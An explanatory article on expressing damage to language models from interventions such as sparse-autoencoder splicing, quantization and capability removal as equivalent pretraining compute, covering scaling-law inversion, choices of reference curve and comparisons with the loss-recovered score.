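# Measuring damage to a language model in equivalent pretraining compute

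## What does it mean to price damage to a model in pretraining compute?

Equivalent pretraining compute measures how much worse a language model has become at predicting text. Engineers and researchers alter language models to study how they work, to run them on cheaper hardware, or to remove their knowledge of a subject such as virology. Most such changes make the model less accurate. The measure expresses this loss as the compute needed to train an unaltered model to predict text as well as the altered one does. If that is a tenth of the compute used to train the original model, the alteration has in effect undone nine tenths of the training, at least as far as average prediction goes.

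### Loss

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To score the model, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, the one that actually came next, and average over many tokens. The result is the cross-entropy loss, which is measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score 0, and one that always gave it a probability of one half would score 0.69. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small four-layer model with a loss of 2.71 nats, which means that the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the right tokens is about 1 in 15.

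Differences in loss look smaller than they are. Lowering the loss per word by ΔL multiplies the probability of a text of *n* words by e^(*n*ΔL), as Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. So a rise from 2.71 to 2.84 nats makes a typical passage of 100 tokens more than 400,000 times less probable under the model. We can't tell from the loss alone whether that is a lot of damage or a little.

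### Compute and the scaling law

Pretraining is the long first stage of a model's training, in which an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) over billions or trillions of tokens so that the next-token loss falls. Its cost is usually a count of floating-point operations, or FLOPs: single additions and multiplications, a total and not a speed. The standard estimate is

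C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), on models whose units communicate in discrete pulses, has a convenient example: 2.44 billion parameters and 7.1 billion tokens come to about 10^20 FLOPs.

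The same compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text, and the choice affects how well the model performs. Hanada recounts the best-known case, in which the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute on a quarter of the data. A model is compute-optimal if its split between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss for the compute spent. The optimal ratio isn't fixed: it was about 20 tokens per parameter in the Chinchilla work but is nearer 3 for the spiking models.

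Among compute-optimal models, loss falls with compute along a smooth curve, called a scaling law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, give the form that most of this literature uses (the letters vary from paper to paper):

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a).

E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. Text is not fully predictable (a sentence that begins "Her name is" can go on in thousands of ways), so even a perfect model would be unsure what comes next. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows the Chinchilla work in identifying E with the entropy of natural text, which no amount of data or parameters removes. The second term is the reducible loss. A sets its overall size, and the exponent *a* sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Some fits leave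 E out, and Barkeshli and colleagues find that this can reduce the estimated exponent to less than half its proper value.

These curves can extrapolate well. The 10^20-FLOP spiking model used ten times more compute than any model in the fit, and the law predicted a loss of 2.74 nats, close to the measured 2.76.

A fitted law makes the shape concrete. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained six models of 34 to 344 million parameters on educational web text and obtained

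L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10^5 · C^(−0.317).

Their largest model, trained at 20 tokens per parameter, used about 1.42 × 10^19 FLOPs. The scaling law predicts a loss of 2.93 nats for it, of which 2.365 is irreducible and 0.56 is reducible. With an exponent of 0.317, ten times more compute roughly halves the reducible part and doesn't change the irreducible part. Loss therefore falls slowly as compute increases, and most of what follows depends on this.

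### The measure

People want to measure the damage from five main kinds of change to a model, here called interventions. Reconstruction substitution replaces a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading) with an approximation built from parts a person can interpret. Quantization stores the model's numbers at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16. Pruning deletes parameters or whole components. Capability removal aims to leave a model without knowledge of one subject, either by filtering the training data or by confining that knowledge to parameters developers can later delete. Safety fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further, on example answers or on human preferences between answers, so that it behaves acceptably and declines harmful requests.

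For all five, the calculation needs a reference curve, which is the relation between compute and loss for undamaged models. Some researchers take it from the original model's own training run, others from a series of separately trained models. The equivalent compute C_eq is the point at which the reference curve reaches the damaged model's loss:

L(C_eq) = L_damaged.

If the undamaged model used C_0 FLOPs, then

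- recovered fraction = C_eq / C_0
- compute penalty = 1 − C_eq / C_0
- slowdown factor = C_0 / C_eq.

Suppose an intervention raises the loss of the 344-million-parameter model from 2.93 to 3.54 nats. The law of Chudnovsky and colleagues gives a loss of 3.54 nats at 1.42 × 10^18 FLOPs, which is the equivalent compute. The recovered fraction is 10%, the compute penalty is 90%, and the slowdown is tenfold. The table, calculated from the same law, shows how the four quantities change together.

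| Loss (nats) | Equivalent compute (FLOPs) | Recovered fraction | Compute penalty | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.93 | 1.42 × 10^19 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2.95 | 1.28 × 10^19 | 90% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 3.07 | 7.1 × 10^18 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 3.54 | 1.42 × 10^18 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 4.79 | 1.42 × 10^17 | 1% | 99% | 100 |

A model worth "10% of the compute" is wrecked, while most users couldn't tell a model worth "10% less compute" (two rows away in the table) from the original. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) published the first figure of this kind, 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), describes the same result as "roughly 10x less compute", which is equivalent. But *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports penalties, which it describes as "X%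 less compute", so a reader who compares its numbers with the 2024 paper's without converting them will be badly wrong.

Large differences in damage can also look small when expressed as penalties close to 100%. Shilov and colleagues report penalties of 95%, 96% and 99% for three ways of removing biology from a model, which correspond to slowdowns of 20-fold, 25-fold and 100-fold. The slowdown factor is easier to read for heavy damage, and the penalty is easier to read for light damage.

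The recovered fraction can exceed 100%, making the penalty negative, if an intervention lowers the loss on some kind of text. A low fraction is sometimes desirable. When researchers want to remove a capability, they aim for a fraction as close as possible to zero on that subject and to 100% on everything else.

### Why anyone bothers

Gao and colleagues proposed the measure because raw loss is hard to interpret in an absolute sense. No model can reach zero loss, and the lowest achievable loss has to be estimated and varies with the text. The compute needed to lower loss by one nat also depends on the starting point. Shilov and colleagues give the example that going from a loss of 10 to 9, near random guessing, takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2. For the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decompose, a rise from 2.71 to 2.72 nats lowers the recovered fraction of pretraining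 compute to 82.4%. The fraction is 26.9% at 2.84 nats and 8.0% at 3.02. The first 0.01 nats therefore lower it by 17.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 18.9 points for the last 0.18 nats. Chudnovsky and colleagues, who repeated some of the training documents many times, found that increases in loss of 2 to 4% corresponded to penalties of 19 to 33%, and they argue that loss figures systematically understate the practical harm.

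Compute, by contrast, has a meaningful zero (no training at all), and half as much of it costs about half as much money. It also allows comparisons that loss doesn't, because the same gap in loss corresponds to different gaps in compute depending on how hard the dataset is and how large the model is. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for its choice of metric. The drawback is that equivalent compute is only as accurate as the reference curve used to estimate it, whereas loss is measured directly.

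### Names in the literature

This quantity has no agreed name. Bushnaq and colleagues note that papers rarely report it, and those that do tend to coin a term. Interpretability researchers have informally called it the "compute efficiency hit". Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report an "effective compute slowdown" of 7000× on medical text, although they describe plotting the inverse, the proportion of compute needed to match the loss.

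| Name | Where it occurs | Term used here |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency hit | informal discussion | slowdown factor |
| Pretraining compute recovered | Bushnaq and colleagues | recovered fraction, in percent |
| Compute ratio | Roland and colleagues | recovered fraction, as a decimal |
| Compute-equivalent gain | Chudnovsky and colleagues | recovered fraction, as a decimal |
| Compute-equivalent loss | Chudnovsky and colleagues | compute penalty |
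| Compute penalty | Shilov and colleagues | compute penalty |
| Effective compute slowdown | Rathi and Radford | slowdown factor |

Two of these names are also used for improvements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses compute-equivalent gain for the benefit of techniques applied after training, which it estimates by finding cases where a smaller enhanced model beats a larger plain one. Chudnovsky and colleagues adopted the term for damage, so a "gain" of 0.67 means that a third of the compute is lost. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025), a "compute ratio" of 2.88 means that letting a model look things up in its training data helped as much as using 2.88 times the pretraining compute. That paper calculates its ratio from scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, so it differs from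 Roland and colleagues' ratio in what it measures, as well as in describing an improvement rather than damage.

### Two other costs in the same unit

The compute penalty does not include the compute used to carry out the intervention. Gao and colleagues trained the interpretable replacement for GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens, which would have taken the same compute if the replacement had been perfect. Rathi and Radford use a classifier to label the tokens of the training corpus before filtering it. Running the classifier takes a small fraction of pretraining compute and does not affect the 7000-fold slowdown that the filtering causes. Roland and colleagues' method produces five versions of a model, each with different knowledge, in one training run instead of five. They report this fivefold saving separately from the compute ratios of the versions.

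Shilov and colleagues are less careful. Their method blocks some of the parameter updates during training, so that knowledge of biology collects in a part of the network that they can then delete. They report a 5% compute penalty on general knowledge, and a few paragraphs later they describe a 6% penalty as the computation that the blocking operations require. It can't be that, because they derived the penalty from the finished model's loss. The penalty measures how much worse the model predicts, and it would be the same however much computation the blocking operations required.

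The penalty in pretraining compute is separate from the compute needed to run the changed model, which can fall even as the penalty rises. A quantized model, for example, predicts a little worse but takes fewer resources to run, which is why people quantize models. An interpretable replacement with millions of components predicts worse and also needs more computation for every token. Because a method could also achieve a better loss by using a larger network for each prediction, Roland and colleagues keep the number of active parameters per prediction equal across the methods they compare on their synthetic stories.

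## How is a loss converted into equivalent pretraining compute?

Converting a loss into equivalent pretraining compute means inverting a scaling law to find the compute that would have produced that loss. The algebra is short, but choosing the reference curve takes more care. Four recent papers use four different procedures, and the same damage can correspond to quite different amounts of compute.

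### The inversion formula

Take a reference curve of the usual form, L(C) = E + A·C^(−a). The undamaged model used C_0 FLOPs and has a loss of E + R, where R = A·C_0^(−a) is its reducible loss. An intervention then raises the loss by ΔL. The equivalent compute is the C_eq for which

A·C_eq^(−a) = R + ΔL.

Dividing both sides by R = A·C_0^(−a) removes the constant A:

(C_eq / C_0)^(−a) = (R + ΔL) / R.

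Solving for the ratio gives

recovered fraction = C_eq / C_0 = (R / (R + ΔL))^(1/a).

The right-hand side doesn't contain C_0, so a reader can calculate the fraction from R and a without knowing how many FLOPs the developer spent. The irreducible loss E affects the fraction only through R, which is the model's loss minus E.

For a given exponent *a*, the share of compute lost depends only on the ratio of ΔL to the reducible loss R. An intervention that adds a fifth of R to the loss is therefore equivalent to losing the same share of compute in a small model as in a large one. But R shrinks as models improve, so a fixed ΔL, say 0.05 nats, is equivalent to a larger share for a better model. Since *a* is well below 1 in practice, the exponent 1/*a* is large, and a modest ratio of losses becomes a much larger ratio of compute.

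When ΔL is much smaller than R, the formula simplifies to

recovered fraction ≈ exp(−ΔL / (aR)).

The product aR is the slope of the reference curve at the undamaged model's compute, in nats per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. For the 344-million-parameter model of Chudnovsky and colleagues, it is 0.317 × 0.56, or about 0.18, so a loss increase of 0.018 nats is equivalent to keeping about 90% of the pretraining compute. The slope can be measured from two nearby points on the curve, without estimating the irreducible loss. The approximation becomes inaccurate for heavy damage, which it overstates because the true curve gets steeper toward low compute.

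### An example on the compute-optimal frontier

The Chinchilla work of 2022 fitted a law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A_N / N^0.34 + A_D / D^0.28.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers this law but notes that no universal scaling law exists. The constants are only illustrative here.

The second term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss that comes from its limited training data. A fixed compute budget fixes the product N × D. Raising N by 1% therefore means giving up about 1% of the tokens, which lowers the parameter term by 0.34% of itself and raises the token term by 0.28% of itself. At the best split the two effects cancel, so 0.34 times the parameter term equals 0.28 times the token term, and the reducible loss divides into 45% from parameters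 and 55% from tokens. The proportion is the same at every budget. Both terms must then shrink at the same rate along the compute-optimal frontier (the curve of the lowest loss that each amount of compute can reach), and the exponent is

a = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

An undamaged model might lie on the frontier with R = 0.25 nats. If an intervention raises its loss by 0.05 nats, the recovered fraction is (0.25/0.30)^6.51, or 30.5%. If the intervention raises the loss by 0.25 nats, doubling the reducible loss, the fraction is (1/2)^6.51, or 1.1%. Damage five times as large in nats therefore leaves the model with about one twenty-eighth as much equivalent compute. In a weaker model with R = 0.5 nats, a 0.05-nat increase would give a recovered fraction of 54%.

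The 1.1% corresponds to a model that someone could train. By the same law, it would have 13% of the original's parameters and 8.4% as many training tokens.

### Reference curves from several finished models

Real reference curves come from measurements, and the papers differ in what they measure.

| Procedure | Reference curve | Extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | power law through the final losses of four compute-optimal models, one law per subject area | three smaller undamaged models |
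| Rathi and Radford | interpolation, on logarithmic scales, between compute-optimal models | a series of smaller undamaged models |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | the original model's own training curve | none |
| Roland and colleagues | power law through about 100 evaluations during one undamaged run | none beyond that run |

Shilov and colleagues estimated the frontier directly. They trained undamaged models of 34, 64, 125 and 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, each with the same mixture of subjects and with 20 tokens per parameter. They measured each run's final loss on held-out articles and fitted

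L(C) = α·C^(−β),

a power law without an irreducible term. To price a damaged model, they put its final loss into the law, solved for C, and compared the answer with the compute of the undamaged 254-million-parameter model.

They fitted the law three times: for biology, for neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and for general knowledge. Loss falls at different rates on different subjects, as *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows with a much larger set of models. With one training corpus, loss on science and engineering exam questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 as compute grew from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. On humanities questions it fell from 3.16 to an expected 1.61. A power law through each pair of figures has an exponent of 0.098 for science and 0.146 for the humanities. A 5% rise in loss would then be equivalent to training with 61% of the compute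 for science and 72% for the humanities, so a single curve for both subjects would give the wrong percentage for at least one of them.

Leaving out the irreducible term makes the fit easier, since four points can't determine many constants. But it also makes the law a straight line on logarithmic axes, whereas a law with the term flattens as compute grows. Suppose the law of Chudnovsky and colleagues is correct, and a straight line is drawn between its values at full compute and at one fifty-sixth of that, the range the four Wikipedia models span. A damaged model really worth 50% of the compute would come out at 63% on the line, and one worth 10% would come out at 15%.

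The procedure takes fairly little compute. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the three smaller models together need about a third of the compute of the largest. Developers who fit scaling laws to plan a large run will already have such models. The range of compute the models cover is a bigger limitation. The largest model used only 56 times as much compute as the smallest, so the hundredfold slowdown that Shilov and colleagues report on biology depends on the line continuing below the smallest model's compute.

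Rathi and Radford also trained a series of undamaged models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but used interpolation. They plotted log loss against log compute separately for medical, biological and non-medical text. For each model trained on filtered data, they found the compute at which the undamaged series reaches the same loss. The recovered fraction is that compute divided by the filtered model's compute.

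If interpolation means joining neighbouring points with straight lines, it works well for a curve that flattens, because each line covers only a short stretch. The curve lies slightly below each line, so the fractions come out slightly too high, but by much less than with one line through the whole range. The paper's description is ambiguous, though, because it also gives the relation as a single power law. Interpolation also has no natural way to continue beyond the measured points. The largest model used roughly 890 times the compute of the 61-million-parameter one, so the paper's 7000-fold slowdown is well outside its stated range. It would fall inside if the series included the 13-million-parameter model in the paper's list of architectures.

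Training the smaller models in the stated range adds about 42% to the compute used for the largest. Rathi and Radford filtered at every size, so these extra runs gave them a reference curve and also showed how the recovered fraction changes with scale. They cite Shilov et al. and Held et al. for the approach.

What Held and colleagues calculate is slightly different. They take two error curves, each a power law in compute F, and divide one by the other at equal compute:

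G(F) = γ·F^(Δβ).

γ is the ratio of the two curves' constants, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus that of the curve under study. If Δβ is positive, the curve under study improves more slowly than the baseline and the gap widens with scale. Most of the paper compares curves for different test material, such as American and Nigerian English. An appendix compares different optimizers on the same test text, which is closer to comparing a damaged model with an undamaged one. The optimizers' plain loss curves are hard to tell apart, but the ratios show that one optimizer, Muon, has a clear advantage at small scale that fades as the models grow.

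So G compares losses at equal compute, and the recovered fraction compares compute at equal loss. If the baseline follows a power law with exponent β, one converts into the other:

recovered fraction = G(F)^(−1/β).

With β = 0.1, a loss 5% above the baseline's is equivalent to training the baseline with 61% of the compute. As training compute F grows, this fraction changes in proportion to F^(−Δβ/β), where Δβ is the drop in the exponent caused by filtering. If filtering reduces the exponent on medical text from 0.10 to 0.08, every hundredfold increase in compute divides the fraction by about 2.5. Rathi and Radford found smaller exponents on medical text after filtering, and their filtered models fall further behind with scale.

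Held and colleagues put far more work into finding the frontier. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, trying several sizes at each compute budget and keeping the one with the lowest loss. The two groups that measure damage in compute used existing rules to split compute between parameters and tokens. If a rule is wrong for their data, the reference models are worse than they could be, and damaged models look better by comparison.

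### Reference curves from a single training run

During training, a model's loss passes through every level between its untrained and final values. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to avoid training any extra models. They measured the validation loss of their altered model and found the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. The recovered fraction is the share of the training run completed by that point. Because the number of parameters stays constant, compute is proportional to the number of training tokens.

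The method has no constants to fit and needs only a record of the loss during training, measured on the same text that researchers use to test the altered model. To use another kind of text, such as medical articles, they would need checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to measure the loss again. This isn't possible for many models, because their developers release only the final version. The result also can't exceed 100% of the original pretraining compute, because if an intervention improves the loss, the training run has no later point to compare it with.

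Roland and colleagues dealt with the last problem by fitting a curve to the run. While an undamaged model trains on all the data, they evaluate its loss on each subject about 100 times, at equal intervals. To these points they fit

L(s) = A·(s + s_0)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and s_0 shifts the curve sideways, so that it can bend near the start. Each subject gets its own three constants. When there are several runs with different random seeds, all of them share one fit, which the paper argues is more stable than fitting each run separately. The number of steps equivalent to a loss ℓ is then

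s = (A/ℓ)^(1/α) − s_0.

They apply this formula to the altered model's loss and to the undamaged model's final loss, and divide the first result by the second.

This law also has no irreducible term, in this case deliberately. A curve that levels off at some loss gives no equivalent compute for a model with a lower loss. This is especially a problem on a single run, because a model of fixed size levels off at a loss that includes its parameter term as well as E. Without a floor, every positive loss corresponds to some number of steps, and the ratio can exceed 1.

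For the denominator, Roland and colleagues pass the undamaged model's final loss through the fitted curve, even though the number of steps in that run is known exactly. If the curve runs a little high or low near the end, the error then affects both numerator and denominator and largely cancels. This method also makes the undamaged model score 1 on average by construction. As a side effect, their error bars show how much the altered models vary between seeds but don't account for uncertainty in the reference.

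The conversion also has to compare models trained with equal total compute. The method adds modules to the network, so each training step on some of the data takes more compute than it does in the undamaged model. The length of training is therefore adjusted until the total FLOPs match.

In their scaling experiment, they trained undamaged models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with compute-optimal amounts of data. They could have built a frontier from the seven final losses without further training, but they used the loss curve within each size's training run instead. The two methods can give different estimates of equivalent compute.

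### Why a single run's curve overstates the recovered fraction

The Chinchilla constants show the size of the difference. The undamaged model again has R = 0.25 nats, of which 0.113 comes from its limited size and 0.137 from its limited data. Earlier in its training it had the same number of parameters and fewer tokens, so only the second part was larger. The recovered fraction on its own curve is therefore

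(0.137 / (0.137 + ΔL))^(1/0.28).

This is about 33% for ΔL = 0.05 nats, compared with 30.5% on the frontier, and about 2.5% for ΔL = 0.25 nats, compared with 1.1% on the frontier.

| Rise in loss (nats) | Frontier | Model's own curve | Small-damage approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| 0.05 | 30.5% | 32.9% | 27.2% |
| 0.10 | 11.2% | 14.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 0.15% |

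The two curves agree for light damage. At the compute-optimal point, cutting tokens to save a little compute raises the loss as much as cutting parameters to save the same amount, so both curves have the same slope there, about 0.038 nats. They separate for heavier damage because an early checkpoint of a large model is a poor use of compute. At 2.5% of the run, the example model has all its parameters but only 2.5% of its tokens, and its reducible loss is 0.50 nats. A developer with only that much compute would train a smaller model on more text and get 0.44. Matching the damaged model to the checkpoint therefore inflates its equivalent compute, because a competent developer would never have chosen to train a model that way.

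Some evidence suggests that types of text also compare differently on a curve with fixed parameters. Held and colleagues compared regional varieties of English and found that the gaps between them shifted as models grew but hardly changed when a fixed architecture was trained on more tokens. The two reference curves could therefore give estimates that differ by more than the example suggests when damage falls mainly on one kind of text.

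The example also leaves out the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually keep it high for much of the run, so the model learns quickly, and lower it toward the end. While it is high, the parameters keep overshooting, and the loss stays above the level it would settle at with smaller steps. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is therefore worse than a model that finished its learning rate schedule on the same number of tokens. Reference curves from several finished models don't have this problem. In the series that Rathi and Radford trained, for instance, every model's learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak by the end.

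The effect can be large if the decay comes late. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues raised the learning rate over the first tenth of the run, held it constant for the next 80% and lowered it only in the last tenth, so about 90 of their 100 evaluations precede the decay. Suppose that in the example the high learning rate keeps the loss 0.05 nats too high until the last tenth, and the decay then removes the excess. The 0.05 figure is invented, but the argument works for any size. An intervention that raises the loss by 0.05 nats then only undoes the effect of the decay. Reading its recovered fraction directly off the run would give just over 90% instead of 33%. For damage of 0.25 nats, the reading would be 4.0% instead of 2.5%, so the distortion in this example is larger for light damage.

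Converting the undamaged model's final loss to a step count with the fitted curve corrects most of this error. If a late decay lowers the loss of the altered and undamaged models by the same proportion, it multiplies both step counts by roughly the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In the invented example, a curve with no irreducible term and the right slope just before the decay would give about 27% for damage of 0.05 nats, much closer to the frontier's 30.5% than the direct reading is.

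A more thorough remedy is to fork the run at several points and let the learning rate decay on each branch. Held and colleagues mention an earlier suite of models built this way. If each decay takes a tenth as many steps as the run had completed at that point, branches at 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% would add 15% to the training compute. This gives a curve of finished models, although they all still have the same number of parameters.

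All of this assumes that the original model was compute-optimal. Many developers train a smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. Suppose the example model had a quarter of the parameters and four times the tokens, for the same compute. Its reducible loss would be 0.274 nats, which a model on the frontier could match with only 55% of the compute. Damage of 0.05 nats would then leave 21.5% of the compute on the model's own curve. On the frontier, it would leave 18.5% of the compute actually spent, or 34% of the undamaged model's equivalent compute. With that last denominator, the damage looks worse on the model's own curve than on the frontier, rather than better, as before. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly warn that their comparison with the 10% reported for GPT-4 assumes both original models were about equally close to compute-optimal,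 which may not be true.

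## How much of a model do interpretability replacements preserve?

Interpretability replacements preserve about a tenth of a model's pretraining compute, going by the few figures that exist. Gao and colleagues measured 10% when they replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues measured 8 to 12% when they broke a small model's weight matrices into simple parts and kept only the parts that mattered for each token. Interpretability papers more often report a different score, and the GPT-4 replacement gets 98.2% on it.

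### Splicing in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, stands for something a person can name, such as the language of the text. In the version that Gao and colleagues used, the autoencoder takes an activation vector x and calculates

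z = TopK(W_enc·(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec·z + b.

The matrix W_enc turns x into one number per latent. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then adds up the directions of the remaining latents, each scaled by its number, and b is a learned offset. Training minimizes the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂. With so few latents active at a time, the autoencoder can't simply copy its input.

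Researchers test what the reconstruction loses by splicing it into the forward pass, the computation that turns text into a prediction. The model processes a passage as usual up to the chosen layer, where they replace x with x̂ at every token. The remaining layers run unchanged, and the researchers measure the next-token loss. The splice is often in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Later layers get all their information about the text from this vector, so an error in it can affect all of them.

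The spliced model's loss matters because researchers want the latents to explain the original model, and a rise in loss means the original was using information the latents leave out. If GPT-4 with a reconstruction spliced in predicts only as well as a much weaker model, the latents may not cover whatever makes GPT-4 better than the weaker one.

### Loss recovered

The usual score for a replacement is loss recovered, the share of the gap between deleting a component and leaving it intact that the replacement closes. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in this notation is

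loss recovered = (L_zero − L_spliced) / (L_zero − L_clean).

L_clean is the loss of the unaltered model, L_spliced is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace every activation at that point. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one that gives the same loss as zeros, and negative for one that does worse.

Scores tend to cluster near the top, so a small difference in score can mean a large relative difference in damage. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one autoencoder scores 0.972 with a data budget of 5 million and 0.977 with ten times as much. The unrecovered part of the gap falls from 2.8% to 2.3%, so the extra data removes nearly a fifth of the remaining damage.

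### The 2024 exchange

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used loss recovered to evaluate a new design that gave similar reconstructions with about half as many active latents. They announced it in April 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, where Leo Gao, who was working on autoencoders at OpenAI, asked why deletion to zero should be the baseline. In his experiments, deletion to zero completely ruined the model's loss, so recovering 90% might not mean much. He guessed that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss by this standard, although it explains only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities. He suggested the equivalent reduction in compute efficiency as a more natural measure.

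Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the zero baseline was "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred to replace activations with their mean. He liked the idea of a compute measure but thought it would be hard to get the scaling laws precise enough. He also argued that the baseline made no difference to this paper, which only compared two kinds of autoencoder. He was right, because at a given place in a given model, loss recovered and the recovered fraction of compute both fall whenever the loss rises, so they rank autoencoders in the same order. They can still lead to different conclusions about whether the best autoencoder is any good, and about how autoencoders for different models compare.

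Arthur Conmy, another author, didn't think much of the zero baseline either, and said they were using it mostly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. But he objected that the compute measure takes more work, because it requires facts about smaller language models as well as the autoencoder. He also thought it would transfer poorly between sites in the network. Splicing a reconstruction into an attention layer (which moves information between tokens) has little effect on the loss. The effect is larger for an MLP layer (which processes each token separately) and largest for the residual stream. Conmy expected the measure to be a useful alternative to loss recovered, but not to replace it.

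Leo Gao replied that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the one under study, and that many model series already include them. He thought the problem with sites would affect any score based on reconstruction, because some parts of a model carry more important information than others. Conmy then withdrew the objection about sites, saying that anyone could rescale the compute number.

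Suppose that deleting an attention layer leaves a model worth 60% of its compute and replacing the layer leaves one worth 90%. The replacement recovers 30 of the 40 percentage points lost to deletion, or 75%. This score makes sites easier to compare, but it uses deletion as a baseline again, so a reader still needs the 90% to know how good the spliced model is. Another reason the objection about compute is weaker now is that Bushnaq and colleagues read their fractions off the original model's training curve. This requires no extra models, although it tends to overstate the fraction when the damage is heavy.

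### 98.2% of the loss, 10% of the compute

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues published results for their largest autoencoder, which reconstructed GPT-4's residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token. The autoencoder had 16 million latents, about 7% of which were dead (they hadn't activated in 10 million tokens). With the reconstruction in place, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They report the loss recovered, 98.2%, in a footnote.

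Both scores depend on the same rise in loss, ΔL. Let Z be the rise that deletion causes, R the model's reducible loss and *a* the exponent of the scaling law. Then

loss recovered = 1 − ΔL / Z

recovered fraction = (1 + ΔL / R)^(−1/a).

Z is large because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed about the passage. R is small in a good model, and the power 1/*a* magnifies any change in the ratio. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, a recovered fraction of 10% means ΔL is about 42% of the reducible loss. A loss recovered of 98.2% means ΔL is 1.8% of Z. Both are true if Z is about 24 times R, for instance if Z is 9.4 nats and R is 0.4 nats. A model that assigns equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5 nats, 9.5 more than a model with a loss of 2, so this is a plausible size for Z.

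The relation between the two scores differs between models. The table compares Chudnovsky and colleagues' 344-million-parameter model with the stronger model in the Chinchilla example, which has a reducible loss of 0.25 nats and a total loss of 1.94. For both models, the assumed loss after deletion is 10.8 nats, the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens.

| Recovered fraction of compute | Loss recovered, 344-million-parameter model | Loss recovered, stronger model |
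|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 92.3% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 76.4% | 97.1% |

A loss recovered score of 98.2% would correspond to half the pretraining compute in the smaller model but only about 4% in the stronger one. A replacement that loses the equivalent of 99% of the stronger model's compute still scores 97.1%, which most readers would consider a success. As models improve, the same proportional loss of compute produces a higher score.

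The 10% figure comes from passages of only 64 tokens, so it is weak evidence of what the reconstruction preserves when GPT-4 processes a long document. It also covers a single layer, and the computation before and after that layer remained unexplained. A larger autoencoder would probably have done better, since the reconstruction error fell smoothly as Gao and colleagues added latents, and the rise in loss fell with it. But they also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Later work still cites the figure. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025), for example, uses it to show how much autoencoders degrade a model, then adjusts the language model to fit the autoencoder.

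### Decomposing the weights of a small model

In spring 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published results from replacing a model's parameters rather than its activations. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 weight matrices as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the incoming activations and produces output along one direction. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents have any effect. The decomposition covers 28 million of the model's parameters and leaves out the table that converts tokens into vectors and back, which holds the other 39 million or so.

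A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each token. This estimate, called causal importance, runs from 0 (the model should predict equally well without the subcomponent) to 1 (the model needs it). On average, 205 subcomponents per token have an importance above zero. To test the decomposition, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask, a number between 0 (deleted) and 1 (full strength). The result depends heavily on how they choose the masks.

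| Subcomponents in use | Loss (nats) | Recovered fraction | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original weights) | 2.71 | 100% | 1 |
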